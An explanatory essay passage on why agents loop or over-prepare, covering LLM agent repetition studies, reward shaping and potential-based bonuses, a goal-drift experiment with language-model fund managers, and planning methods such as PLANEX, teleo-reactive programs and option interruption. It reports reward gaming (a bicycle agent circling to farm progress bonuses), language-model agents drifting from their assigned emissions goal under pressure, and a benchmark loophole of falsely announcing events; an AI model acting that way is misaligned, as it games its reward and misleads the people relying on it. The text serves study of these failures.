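Part of the cause is that the agent loses track of what it has done. Chen and colleagues copied 300 histories and removed the record of the latest completed call from each copy. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 48.8 per cent of samples without the record and 3.3 per cent with it. But over a whole task, a record doesn't always prevent repetition. In about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim, and summaries that listed every action it had tried barely helped.

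The table shows what happened to Qwen3-8B under different remedies.

| Condition | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summarised history | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summaries, with exact repeats blocked | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Summaries, after training with a penalty for each looping step | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| Summaries, after DeLoop training | 6.1% | 25.9% |

DeLoop takes its training examples from the agent's own loops. It pairs each repeated action with the first later action that broke the loop, then trains the model to prefer the one that broke it. The trained model needed 4.67 steps per task instead of 15.

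Runs with loops fail more often. Qwen3-8B failed 85 per cent of runs with loops and 68 per cent of those without, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 per cent and 12 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because harder tasks cause both loops and failures. The training results are better evidence of whether loops cause failures. Nearly eliminating loops left Qwen3-8B's success rate almost unchanged, so looping wasn't the main cause of its failures. The success rates of two larger Qwen models rose by about 7 percentage points after the training, which suggests that loops had been causing some of their failures as well as wasting time.

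Telling a model to stop repeating itself seems to work poorly. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small-model agents solved 42 per cent of their tasks, and 31 per cent of their failed actions exactly repeated an action that had already failed in the same run. Instructing the model not to repeat itself did not help, and quoting the failed action in the feedback made the model more likely to repeat it. When a constraint ruled out repeats, the model wrote different calls instead of rewording the old ones.

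Stronger models loop too. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links, with a limit of 30 steps. The best model, Gemini 3.1, succeeded in 96 per cent of easy games, where the shortest route took three or four clicks, but in only 29 per cent of hard ones, where it took seven or eight. The researchers found that the models usually began with a sensible strategy, such as heading for a broad topic with many links. When that failed, even the strongest models often circled among pages instead of finding another way, although the prompt listed every page already visited.

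These agents keep repeating steps that are clearly worth less than acting, until a step limit stops them. They don't choose another step because they have judged it worth more than acting, so their failure differs from the one at the kiln. From outside, though, both look like an agent that is always busy and never finishes.

### When a bonus for progress pays for going in circles

An agent that receives a reward only at the goal may take a very long time to learn how to get there. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. If they set these rewards carelessly, the agent can get more reward by repeating the same progress than by reaching the goal.

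Suppose a designer wants one brick and rewards it with 10, which ends the task. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 whenever the agent brings clay to the empty kiln. Taking the clay out again costs nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, bringing clay and firing it is worth

1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

Carrying the same clay in and out forever earns 1 every second step, and this stream of rewards is worth about 50.3. The agent never fires the kiln, and would do so only if a brick were worth about 50.

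Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the starting point. On each lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius, it would be rewarded for getting about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, then ride back the same distance without penalty. If the goal were 1,000 metres away, 17 laps would earn more reward for progress than riding straight to it.

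#### Bonuses that cancel

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without creating such loops. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its "potential", which is higher for situations that seem closer to the goal. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns the bonus

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The agent gains when it moves to a higher potential and gives the gain back when it returns. Along a run through situations *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

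[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After *n* steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Without discounting, a loop ends at the potential where it began, so its bonuses add up to zero. With discounting and bounded potentials, the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) shrinks towards zero over time, so every endless run earns −Φ(*s*₀) in bonuses. A run that finishes earns the same if the end of the task has a potential of zero. The bonuses then add the same amount to every policy, so they can't change which one is best.

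In the kiln example, the potential is 1 when the kiln holds clay and 0 otherwise. Bringing clay now gives a bonus of 0.99. Taking it out a step later gives a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the round trip adds nothing. Firing the clay gives a reward of 10 minus the lost potential of 1, or 9. Bringing clay and firing it is therefore worth 0.99 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.9, the same as without the bonus.

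Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may find another bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged there, but cannot rely on it elsewhere.

The cancellation works only with discounting or a task that is certain to end. Suppose γ = 1, the potential of a kiln with clay is still 1, and a brick is worth only 0.5. An agent that brings clay and leaves it there keeps its bonus of 1 forever, whereas firing the clay would take the bonus away and leave the agent with 0.5. Potential-based bonuses also preserve the ranking of policies, so they can't correct an agent whose original rewards already favour waiting.

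### Delaying a goal or acquiring another one

The agent that carries clay in and out is doing what its rewards favor, so it is not putting off its goal. Only the designer wanted a brick. The agent in the opening case does want bricks, and it would fire the kiln if it learned that the next step was its last. An agent that had come to value clay for its own sake would use that last step to fetch more clay.

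Kumar and Kokotajlo conceded that agents often come to pursue means as ends. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call it "intrinsification" when an AI system adopts an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Arike, Donoway and colleagues looked for early signs of intrinsification.

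In their experiment, a language model managed a simulated investment fund. Its instructions set the overall goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but told it to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent was to return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The simulation fixed when the fund would reach that size, after 2 to 64 trading quarters, but the agent had to check for itself whether it had. From that point, the agent had 10 quarters to change course.

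Arike and colleagues compared each agent with one that had pursued low emissions from the start, and measured two kinds of drift on scales from 0 to 1:

- Drift through action is the shortfall in the share of the budget that the agent invested in low-emission stocks. If the comparison agent invested 80 per cent and the tested agent 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction is the excess share of high-emission stocks that the agent still held at the end.

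The experiments covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs for each setting. Drift generally increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. But in the hardest setting, where the agent also faced pressure from news and emails to favour profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for drift through inaction reached 0.72. The paper calls this drift "noteworthy" in one place and "minimal" in another, but "noteworthy" fits a score of 0.72 better.

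The models drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put almost all its new money into the right stocks when there was no outside pressure, but after longer profit phases it increasingly failed to sell its old stocks.

#### What caused the drift

When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the agent's portfolio but erased its history, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. The size and complexity of the portfolio therefore can't explain the drift either.

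Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, which serve no goal, and kept the messages the agents had received. The agents then did worse the more random strings their history contained, and the models most prone to drift tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, an agent can keep buying profitable stocks by copying its earlier purchases, without having adopted profit as a goal.

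When Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end to state the goal it was following, the answers showed a similar pattern. Without outside pressure, the agents that had drifted almost always described a mixture of low emissions and profit. Under pressure, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes named profit alone, and GPT-4o mini did so much more often than the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated the original goal.

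Four features of the experiment limit what it can show about intrinsification:

- The instructions assigned profit as a subgoal. The agents did not choose it as a means and then come to value it.
- Both goals came from a prompt, so the results don't cover goals that a model acquires in training.
- The agents were simple and the models are now old. Arike and colleagues themselves advise against using the test to compare newer frontier models, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it too easy.
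- The agents had only 10 quarters to change course. One that still held high-emission stocks may have given up its original goal, or may have been going to sell them in the eleventh quarter.

Telling the agents that the next quarter was the last would help show whether an agent was only delaying or now valued profit for its own sake. The first kind would have a reason to sell, while the second would keep its most profitable stocks. The two would also need different remedies. A deadline or a penalty for waiting can get the delaying agent to act, but it would only make the other agent pursue profit faster.

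## How an agent can watch for the goal while it prepares

Kumar and Kokotajlo proposed that an agent can avoid endless preparation by watching for its goal while it prepares. They gave no procedure for this, but researchers in robotics and planning have developed several since the early 1970s.

Suppose a robot's goal is to get a brick. The only brick it knows of is on a high shelf, so it plans to walk to a storeroom, pick up a ladder, carry it to the shelf, climb it and grab the brick. While it is walking to the storeroom, someone leaves another brick on the floor. The robot no longer needs the ladder, but if it simply carries out its plan, it will fetch the ladder anyway.

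### Testing conditions from the goal downward

The Stanford Research Institute had a mobile robot that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. Fikes designed PLANEX to carry out only the part of a plan that the robot still needs to complete its task (*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971).

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), STRIPS stores each plan in a "triangle table". Each step has a column that lists the facts it makes true and shows how long they stay true as later steps run. Another column lists what the steps need from the starting situation. From this table, PLANEX can work out what must already be true for the plan to succeed from any step onwards. This set of facts, called a "kernel", leaves out anything the remaining steps will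 bring about themselves.

For the robot that wants a brick, the kernels look roughly like this, starting from the goal:

| What must be true | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| It is holding a brick | Stop |
| A brick is within reach | Grab it |
| A ladder stands under the shelf, and a brick is on the shelf | Climb the ladder |
| It is carrying a ladder, and a brick is on the shelf | Carry the ladder to the shelf |
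| It is beside a ladder, and a brick is on the shelf | Pick up the ladder |
| A ladder is in the storeroom, and a brick is on the shelf | Walk to the storeroom |

PLANEX tests the kernels from the top, takes the step that goes with the first true one, and then tests them all again. If a loose brick is lying just inside the storeroom, the robot finds it when it arrives and grabs it without touching the ladder. If someone has taken the brick from the shelf and no other brick is within reach, no kernel is true, so STRIPS makes a new plan and the robot doesn't fetch the ladder needlessly.

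Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that plans to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX lets the robot use that box because STRIPS has replaced the name of the particular box with a variable that can stand for any box. Testing from the goal also removes some useless preparation from the plan. If STRIPS includes a step and then another that undoes it, PLANEX skips both, because the situation is the same after the two steps as before them.

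Making a new plan after every step would also catch lucky changes, but Fikes and colleagues thought it would take too much computation. Their methods are still in use. A recent blog post with the same title as their paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes programs that learn planning rules by reasoning backwards from goals and replacing names with variables. According to the post, these rules outperform the previous state of the art.

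#### Testing while the robot acts

PLANEX tests its kernels only between steps. If the new brick is halfway to the storeroom and the walk counts as one step, the robot passes the brick without stopping. By the time PLANEX next tests the kernels, the brick is out of reach.

More than twenty years later, Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* proposed testing conditions continuously. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true, and keeps testing every condition as it acts. With the rules in the table, the robot stops walking as soon as a condition higher up becomes true, so it stops for the brick halfway along its route.

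When an ordinary program calls another, it usually stops running until the other has finished. A program that calls "fetch the ladder" therefore cannot detect a brick in the meantime unless the programmer has provided for an interruption. In Nilsson's system, the higher-level program keeps testing its own conditions while a lower-level one runs. For example, one of his programs sends a robot around an obstacle by way of an intermediate point, but if the direct path clears, the robot abandons that point and heads straight for its destination.

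A teleo-reactive program is certain to reach its goal if sensing and acting never go wrong, at least one condition is always true, and every action leads to a condition higher in the list. Nilsson calls this last requirement the regression property. Such a program can't prepare forever, because each action moves it further up a finite list. Occasional errors only delay it, as long as the environment doesn't block its actions too often.

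A condition that is stricter than necessary can remove this protection. Nilsson warns against such conditions because the action itself may make them false. If the rule for climbing also required the robot to be standing on the floor, that condition would become false as soon as the robot stepped onto the ladder. The next rule that applied would be the one for picking up the ladder, so the robot would get off, pick it up, put it back under the shelf and start climbing again, without ever reaching the brick. This program lacks the regression property, because its rule for climbing no longer gets the robot to the top.

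A fixed order of rules works best for a goal that the agent either achieves or doesn't, as Nilsson assumes. The same is true of Kumar and Kokotajlo's rule about obvious actions. If the goal can be achieved to different degrees, the agent has to compare values to decide whether more preparation is worthwhile.

### Dropping a subtask when switching is worth more

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) describe a way to make this comparison within reinforcement learning. They define an "option" as a subtask with its own policy, a set of situations in which it can start, and a rule for when it ends. "Fetch the ladder" could be one option and "get the brick on the floor" another. The agent uses an overall policy to choose among options.

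Normally, an agent finishes one option before choosing the next. Sutton and colleagues let it reconsider at every step. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o from situation s and then following the overall policy. Let V(s) be the value of dropping o and letting the overall policy choose again. The agent interrupts the option if

Q(s, o) < V(s).

Suppose the robot must get a brick in as few steps as possible, so each step earns a reward of −1. It is fetching the ladder and needs 40 more steps to get the brick down from the shelf. It then sees a brick on the floor five steps away. Continuing is worth −40 and switching is worth −5, so it switches. If the brick on the floor were 60 steps away, the robot would keep going for the ladder.

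#### The interruption theorem

Sutton and colleagues prove that a policy that interrupts options in this way is at least as valuable as the original from every starting situation. It is strictly better if there is any chance that an interruption will occur. The result holds even if the agent doesn't take every opportunity to interrupt.

The proof compares the policies one option at a time:

1. Let the agent interrupt its first option if switching is worth more, and then follow the original policy without further interruptions.
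2. If no interruption occurs, the agent does exactly what it would have done anyway.
3. If an interruption occurs in situation s, the agent gives up Q(s, o) and gains V(s), which is larger. On average, allowing an interruption in the first option therefore can't reduce the agent's reward.
4. The same argument applies to the second option, the third, and so on. In the limit, the agent can interrupt any option, and its value has not fallen at any stage.

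In one example, an agent has to cross an open area as quickly as possible. Each of its seven options takes it straight to a particular landmark from anywhere within range. If it has to reach each landmark before heading for the next, its best route takes 600 steps. When it can interrupt its options, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The best possible route takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps.

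Another example is closer to the problem of preparing for too long. An object at rest at position 0 has to come to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1. The other brings it to rest at position 2, but works only from positions beyond 0.5. Without interruption, the object has to slow almost to a halt at position 1 and then speed up again, and the trip takes more than 200 steps. With interruption, the agent can switch to the second option once the object is past 0.5, without stopping at 1 first, and the trip takes 121 steps.

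The original theorem concerns total reward, but *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to agents that maximise their average reward per step.

Sutton and colleagues describe interruption as an improvement that takes almost no extra computation. A planner that has already computed the values only needs to compare them at each step, which takes far less work than computing them did. But this assumes the agent knows what situation it is in. The robot can't compare the brick on the floor with the one on the shelf until it has noticed the brick on the floor, and looking for it may take time.

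Nilsson's programs also do a lot of extra work because they keep testing conditions that are irrelevant to the current situation or that a programmer could have predicted. He recommends them only where the tests are fast compared with events in the world.

### How often to look

Neither Nilsson nor Sutton and colleagues work out how often an agent should look when looking has a cost. A simple derivation gives an idea. Suppose that:

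- each check costs c;
- chances to reach the goal turn up at random, at an average rate of λ per step;
- each chance remains available until the agent takes it;
- each step of delay in taking a chance loses d.

If the agent checks every T steps, checking costs c/T per step. A chance that turns up at a random time between checks waits T/2 steps on average, so delay costs λdT/2 per step. The total cost per step is

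c/T + λdT/2.

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/λd).

With c = 1, λ = 0.02 and d = 1, the agent should check every 10 steps, for a total loss of 0.2 per step. The interval needn't be exact, because checking every 5 or 20 steps raises the loss only to 0.25. Because of the square root, chances have to become four times as common before the agent should check twice as often.

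This quantifies the advice in the P₂B comments to think about the goal "every once in a while". The right interval depends on the circumstances, so occasional attention may be far too little or a waste of effort.

#### Chances that expire

The answer changes if a chance doesn't last. Suppose each chance is worth v and disappears after w steps. An agent that checks at least every w steps catches them all. If it checks less often, it catches only a fraction w/T of them, and its net gain per step from checking is

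(λw(v − dw/2) − c)/T.

When the number in brackets is positive, a shorter interval is better, so the agent should check at least every w steps. When it is negative, the agent shouldn't check at all. Checking every w steps or less often loses more than it gains, and checking more often can't help because each check then catches fewer chances.

For example, suppose chances last four steps and the other figures are the same as before. Checking every 10 steps now catches only 40 per cent of them. The agent should check every four steps if each chance is worth more than 14.5, and ignore them and keep preparing if each is worth less. If a chance lasts only one step, the agent has to either check at every step or not check at all.

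The cut-off is less sharp when it is uncertain how long a chance will last. If each chance has a 10 per cent risk of disappearing at every step, an agent that checks every 10 steps still catches nearly two-thirds of them.

#### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied a similar trade-off experimentally, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and the agent scores points by reaching them. A "bold" agent completes its current plan before reconsidering what to do, while a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

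Bold agents did better than cautious agents when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. The result reversed when the world changed quickly, because bold agents kept following outdated plans.

The formula for checking has the same pattern. The table gives the cost per step when c = 1 and d = 1 for a cautious agent that checks at every step and a bold agent whose plans last 100 steps.

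| Chances per step | Cautious agent | Bold agent | Best interval | Cost at best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.11 | About 32 steps | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10 steps | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 10.01 | About 3 steps | 0.63 |

The formula is much simpler than Tileworld, where holes vanish and an agent can pursue only one at a time, so it explains the direction of the results but can't predict the scores. In the table, an agent that reconsiders at an intermediate interval does better than the other two at every rate of change. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it can't do that with a fixed interval.

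### Knowing in advance what to look for

An agent can get closer to this ideal by working out beforehand which changes would matter. The robot's rules cover a brick on the floor, because the last step of its plan is to grab any brick within reach, but not a long hooked pole left by the shelf. The robot could use the pole to pull the brick down, but no step in its plan involves a pole, so it would walk past the pole to get the ladder.

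*Computing Opportunities to Augment Plans for Novel Replanning during Execution* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2021) presents a method for finding such opportunities. In its example, a robot needs several documents. It already has them in a locked briefcase but has no key, so it plans to collect copies from several rooms. If the robot comes across the key, its plan still works, so a system that replans only when something goes wrong would ignore the key and keep collecting copies.

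The algorithm starts from the goal and works backwards through the plan. For each result the plan needs, it looks for other actions that would produce the same result but that the robot couldn't use at the start. It then records the missing facts that ruled those actions out, such as having the key. It includes only facts that none of the robot's actions can change, since the robot has to rely on luck for those.

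While carrying out the plan, the robot checks only the recorded facts. If one becomes true, it makes a new plan and switches if the new plan costs less than the rest of the old one. In an example with three documents, moving to another room costs 10 and picking up a document costs 1, so the original plan costs 23. If the robot finds the key after picking up the first copy, it can take the other two documents from the briefcase, and the total cost falls to 3.

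Borrajo and Veloso tested the method on problems with 5 to 40 documents and rooms. They compared it with a system that replanned whenever anything changed, which happened after every action because the robot always saw some new object. Measured relative to the time needed to make the first plan, their method's total time was about a tenth of the other system's, and the robot's actions cost almost the same. Finding the key early cut the cost of those actions by 80 to 90 per cent compared with the original plan, and finding it halfway through cut the cost by about half.

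These results come from one kind of task, which Borrajo and Veloso offer as an illustration. The method also looks only for other ways to achieve what the plan already calls for. The robot would recognise the pole as an opportunity if it knew how to use one, but it could miss a chance to reach its goal in a completely different way.

#### How people remember suspended goals

People face a similar problem when they put off a goal until a better moment. In *Opportunistic Memory*, Hammond (1989) proposed that a planner should store a blocked goal in memory together with the opportunities it expects might arise. The planner can then recall the goal in the normal course of interpreting its surroundings, without a separate search for opportunities. Hammond illustrated the idea with TRUCKER, a program that schedules delivery routes, and RUNNER, which plans errands.

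Patalano, Seifert and Hammond (1993), in *Predictive Encoding*, apply this idea to human memory. They suggest that when people suspend a goal, they link it to features of situations in which they could probably achieve it. Noticing one of those features later reminds them of the goal. The checking takes little effort because it is part of ordinary perception, but people have to work out the right features in advance.

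According to Seifert and Patalano (2001), in *Opportunism in Memory*, a good reminder is required for the goal, clearly signals a chance to achieve it, and is easy for people to recognise. For someone who needs a brick, "a loose brick" would be a good reminder, but "a floor" would be a poor one because floors are everywhere and seldom have bricks on them.

Experiments on this theory found that people tend to prepare for opportunities that are too specific. Someone who wants to remove a stuck ring may plan to use Vaseline and then fail to recognise that another lubricant would work. People recognised a wider range of opportunities when the experimenters told them to store only the general requirements of their plan. STRIPS does something similar when it replaces a particular box with a variable.

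To watch for its goal, an agent has to remember it. Someone who has to bring home milk may pass a shop without realising that it sells milk, or they may forget that they need any. Checking more often would help in the first case but not in the second, because the person no longer knows what to check for.

### Language-model agents that have to wait

Language-model agents often handle waiting badly. Microsoft's *Tell me when*, from October 2025, gives the example of an agent that has to watch an inbox for a reply or follow a price for several days. The agent can read emails and prices but fails because it doesn't know when to check them. In a later post, Microsoft attributes much of the trouble to the way these agents work, which assumes that the world changes only when they act. An agent waiting for concert tickets to go on sale may therefore keep reloading the page, even though this doesn't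 make the sale start sooner.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured this behaviour with 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, including email, a calendar and a stock-trading site. In one task, the agent has to watch a music feed and "like" a new song if its lyrics mention the subway. The benchmark records whether the agent completes each task, how quickly it reacts and how much text the model processes.

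In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent could do well on many of the others by waiting until just before the end and announcing that the event had occurred.

Maldaner and colleagues compared two ways of waiting. With a "sleep" tool, the agent chooses how long to pause, then has to look at the page again. With a "wait_for" tool, the agent specifies a condition, and the tool monitors the page for changes that seem to meet it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on tasks that lasted 40 minutes.

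| Waiting tool | Cost | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| sleep | $4.65 | 56% |
| wait_for | $0.48 | 69% |

The cheaper method also completed more tasks, so the agent didn't save money simply by monitoring less carefully. A tool like wait_for lowers c, the cost of each check in the formula. If each check costs a hundredth as much, the agent can check ten times as often for a tenth of the total cost.

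The agents also had to remember what they were watching for. An agent can check whether a post has reached 100 likes by looking once, but to check whether it has gained 100 likes, the agent must remember the starting number. Maldaner and colleagues point out that an agent with a long history can easily forget that number.

These tasks test only part of what Kumar and Kokotajlo had in mind. The agents have to wait for an event and respond to it, but they have no long preparation to do while they wait. The results show that a better way of watching can take far fewer resources, but they don't show whether language-model agents can watch for a goal while they work towards it.

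### Chances the agent sees and declines

Watching for a chance to reach the goal helps an agent that would take the chance if it noticed one, but not an agent that would still rate further preparation more highly. Bansal and colleagues' robot compared the scene with a picture of its goal every time it replanned, and still stalled just short of the goal.

At the kiln, being able to reconsider can make the agent do worse. Suppose the agent has an option to fetch clay once and then press the button, and its overall policy always chooses that option. If the agent can't interrupt the option, it makes one trip, presses the button, and gets two bricks if the kiln survives. The table shows what happens if it can reconsider after each trip.

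| Kiln | Value without interruption | Value with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent chance of collapse on each trip (γ = 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| Never collapses (γ = 1) | 2 | 0 |

When the kiln may collapse, interruption gives the agent the best possible policy. After one trip, pressing is worth 2 and starting the option again is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the agent fetches more clay. After two trips, pressing is worth 3 and starting again is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so it presses.

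If the kiln never collapses, starting again is always worth one more brick than pressing. So the agent interrupts the option every time it is about to press, and never makes a brick.

The interruption theorem doesn't prevent this because the last step of its proof fails here. At each stage of the proof, the agent eventually goes back to the original policy, and part of its value comes from what it earns afterward. For the last step to work, that part has to shrink to zero as the proof allows more and more interruptions, as it does with discounting and bounded rewards. But at the kiln that never collapses, all the agent's value comes from going back to the original policy and pressing the button. Once it can interrupt every option, it never goes back, so it never earns that value.

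The agent would do better to commit to a fixed number of trips and not reconsider. Frequent checks don't solve this problem, because the agent already compares pressing with fetching after every trip.

Interruption also does nothing when the values are equal. At the full kiln, finishing and waiting are both worth 1. If the agent is partway through an option to wait for ten steps, continuing is worth as much as switching, so it keeps waiting. When the option ends, it may choose to wait for another ten steps. Borrajo and Veloso's robot would also keep its old plan in a tie, because it switches only to a better one. A designer could let the agent switch in a tie, but unless the tie-breaking rule favours finishing, the agent could also switch from finishing back to waiting.
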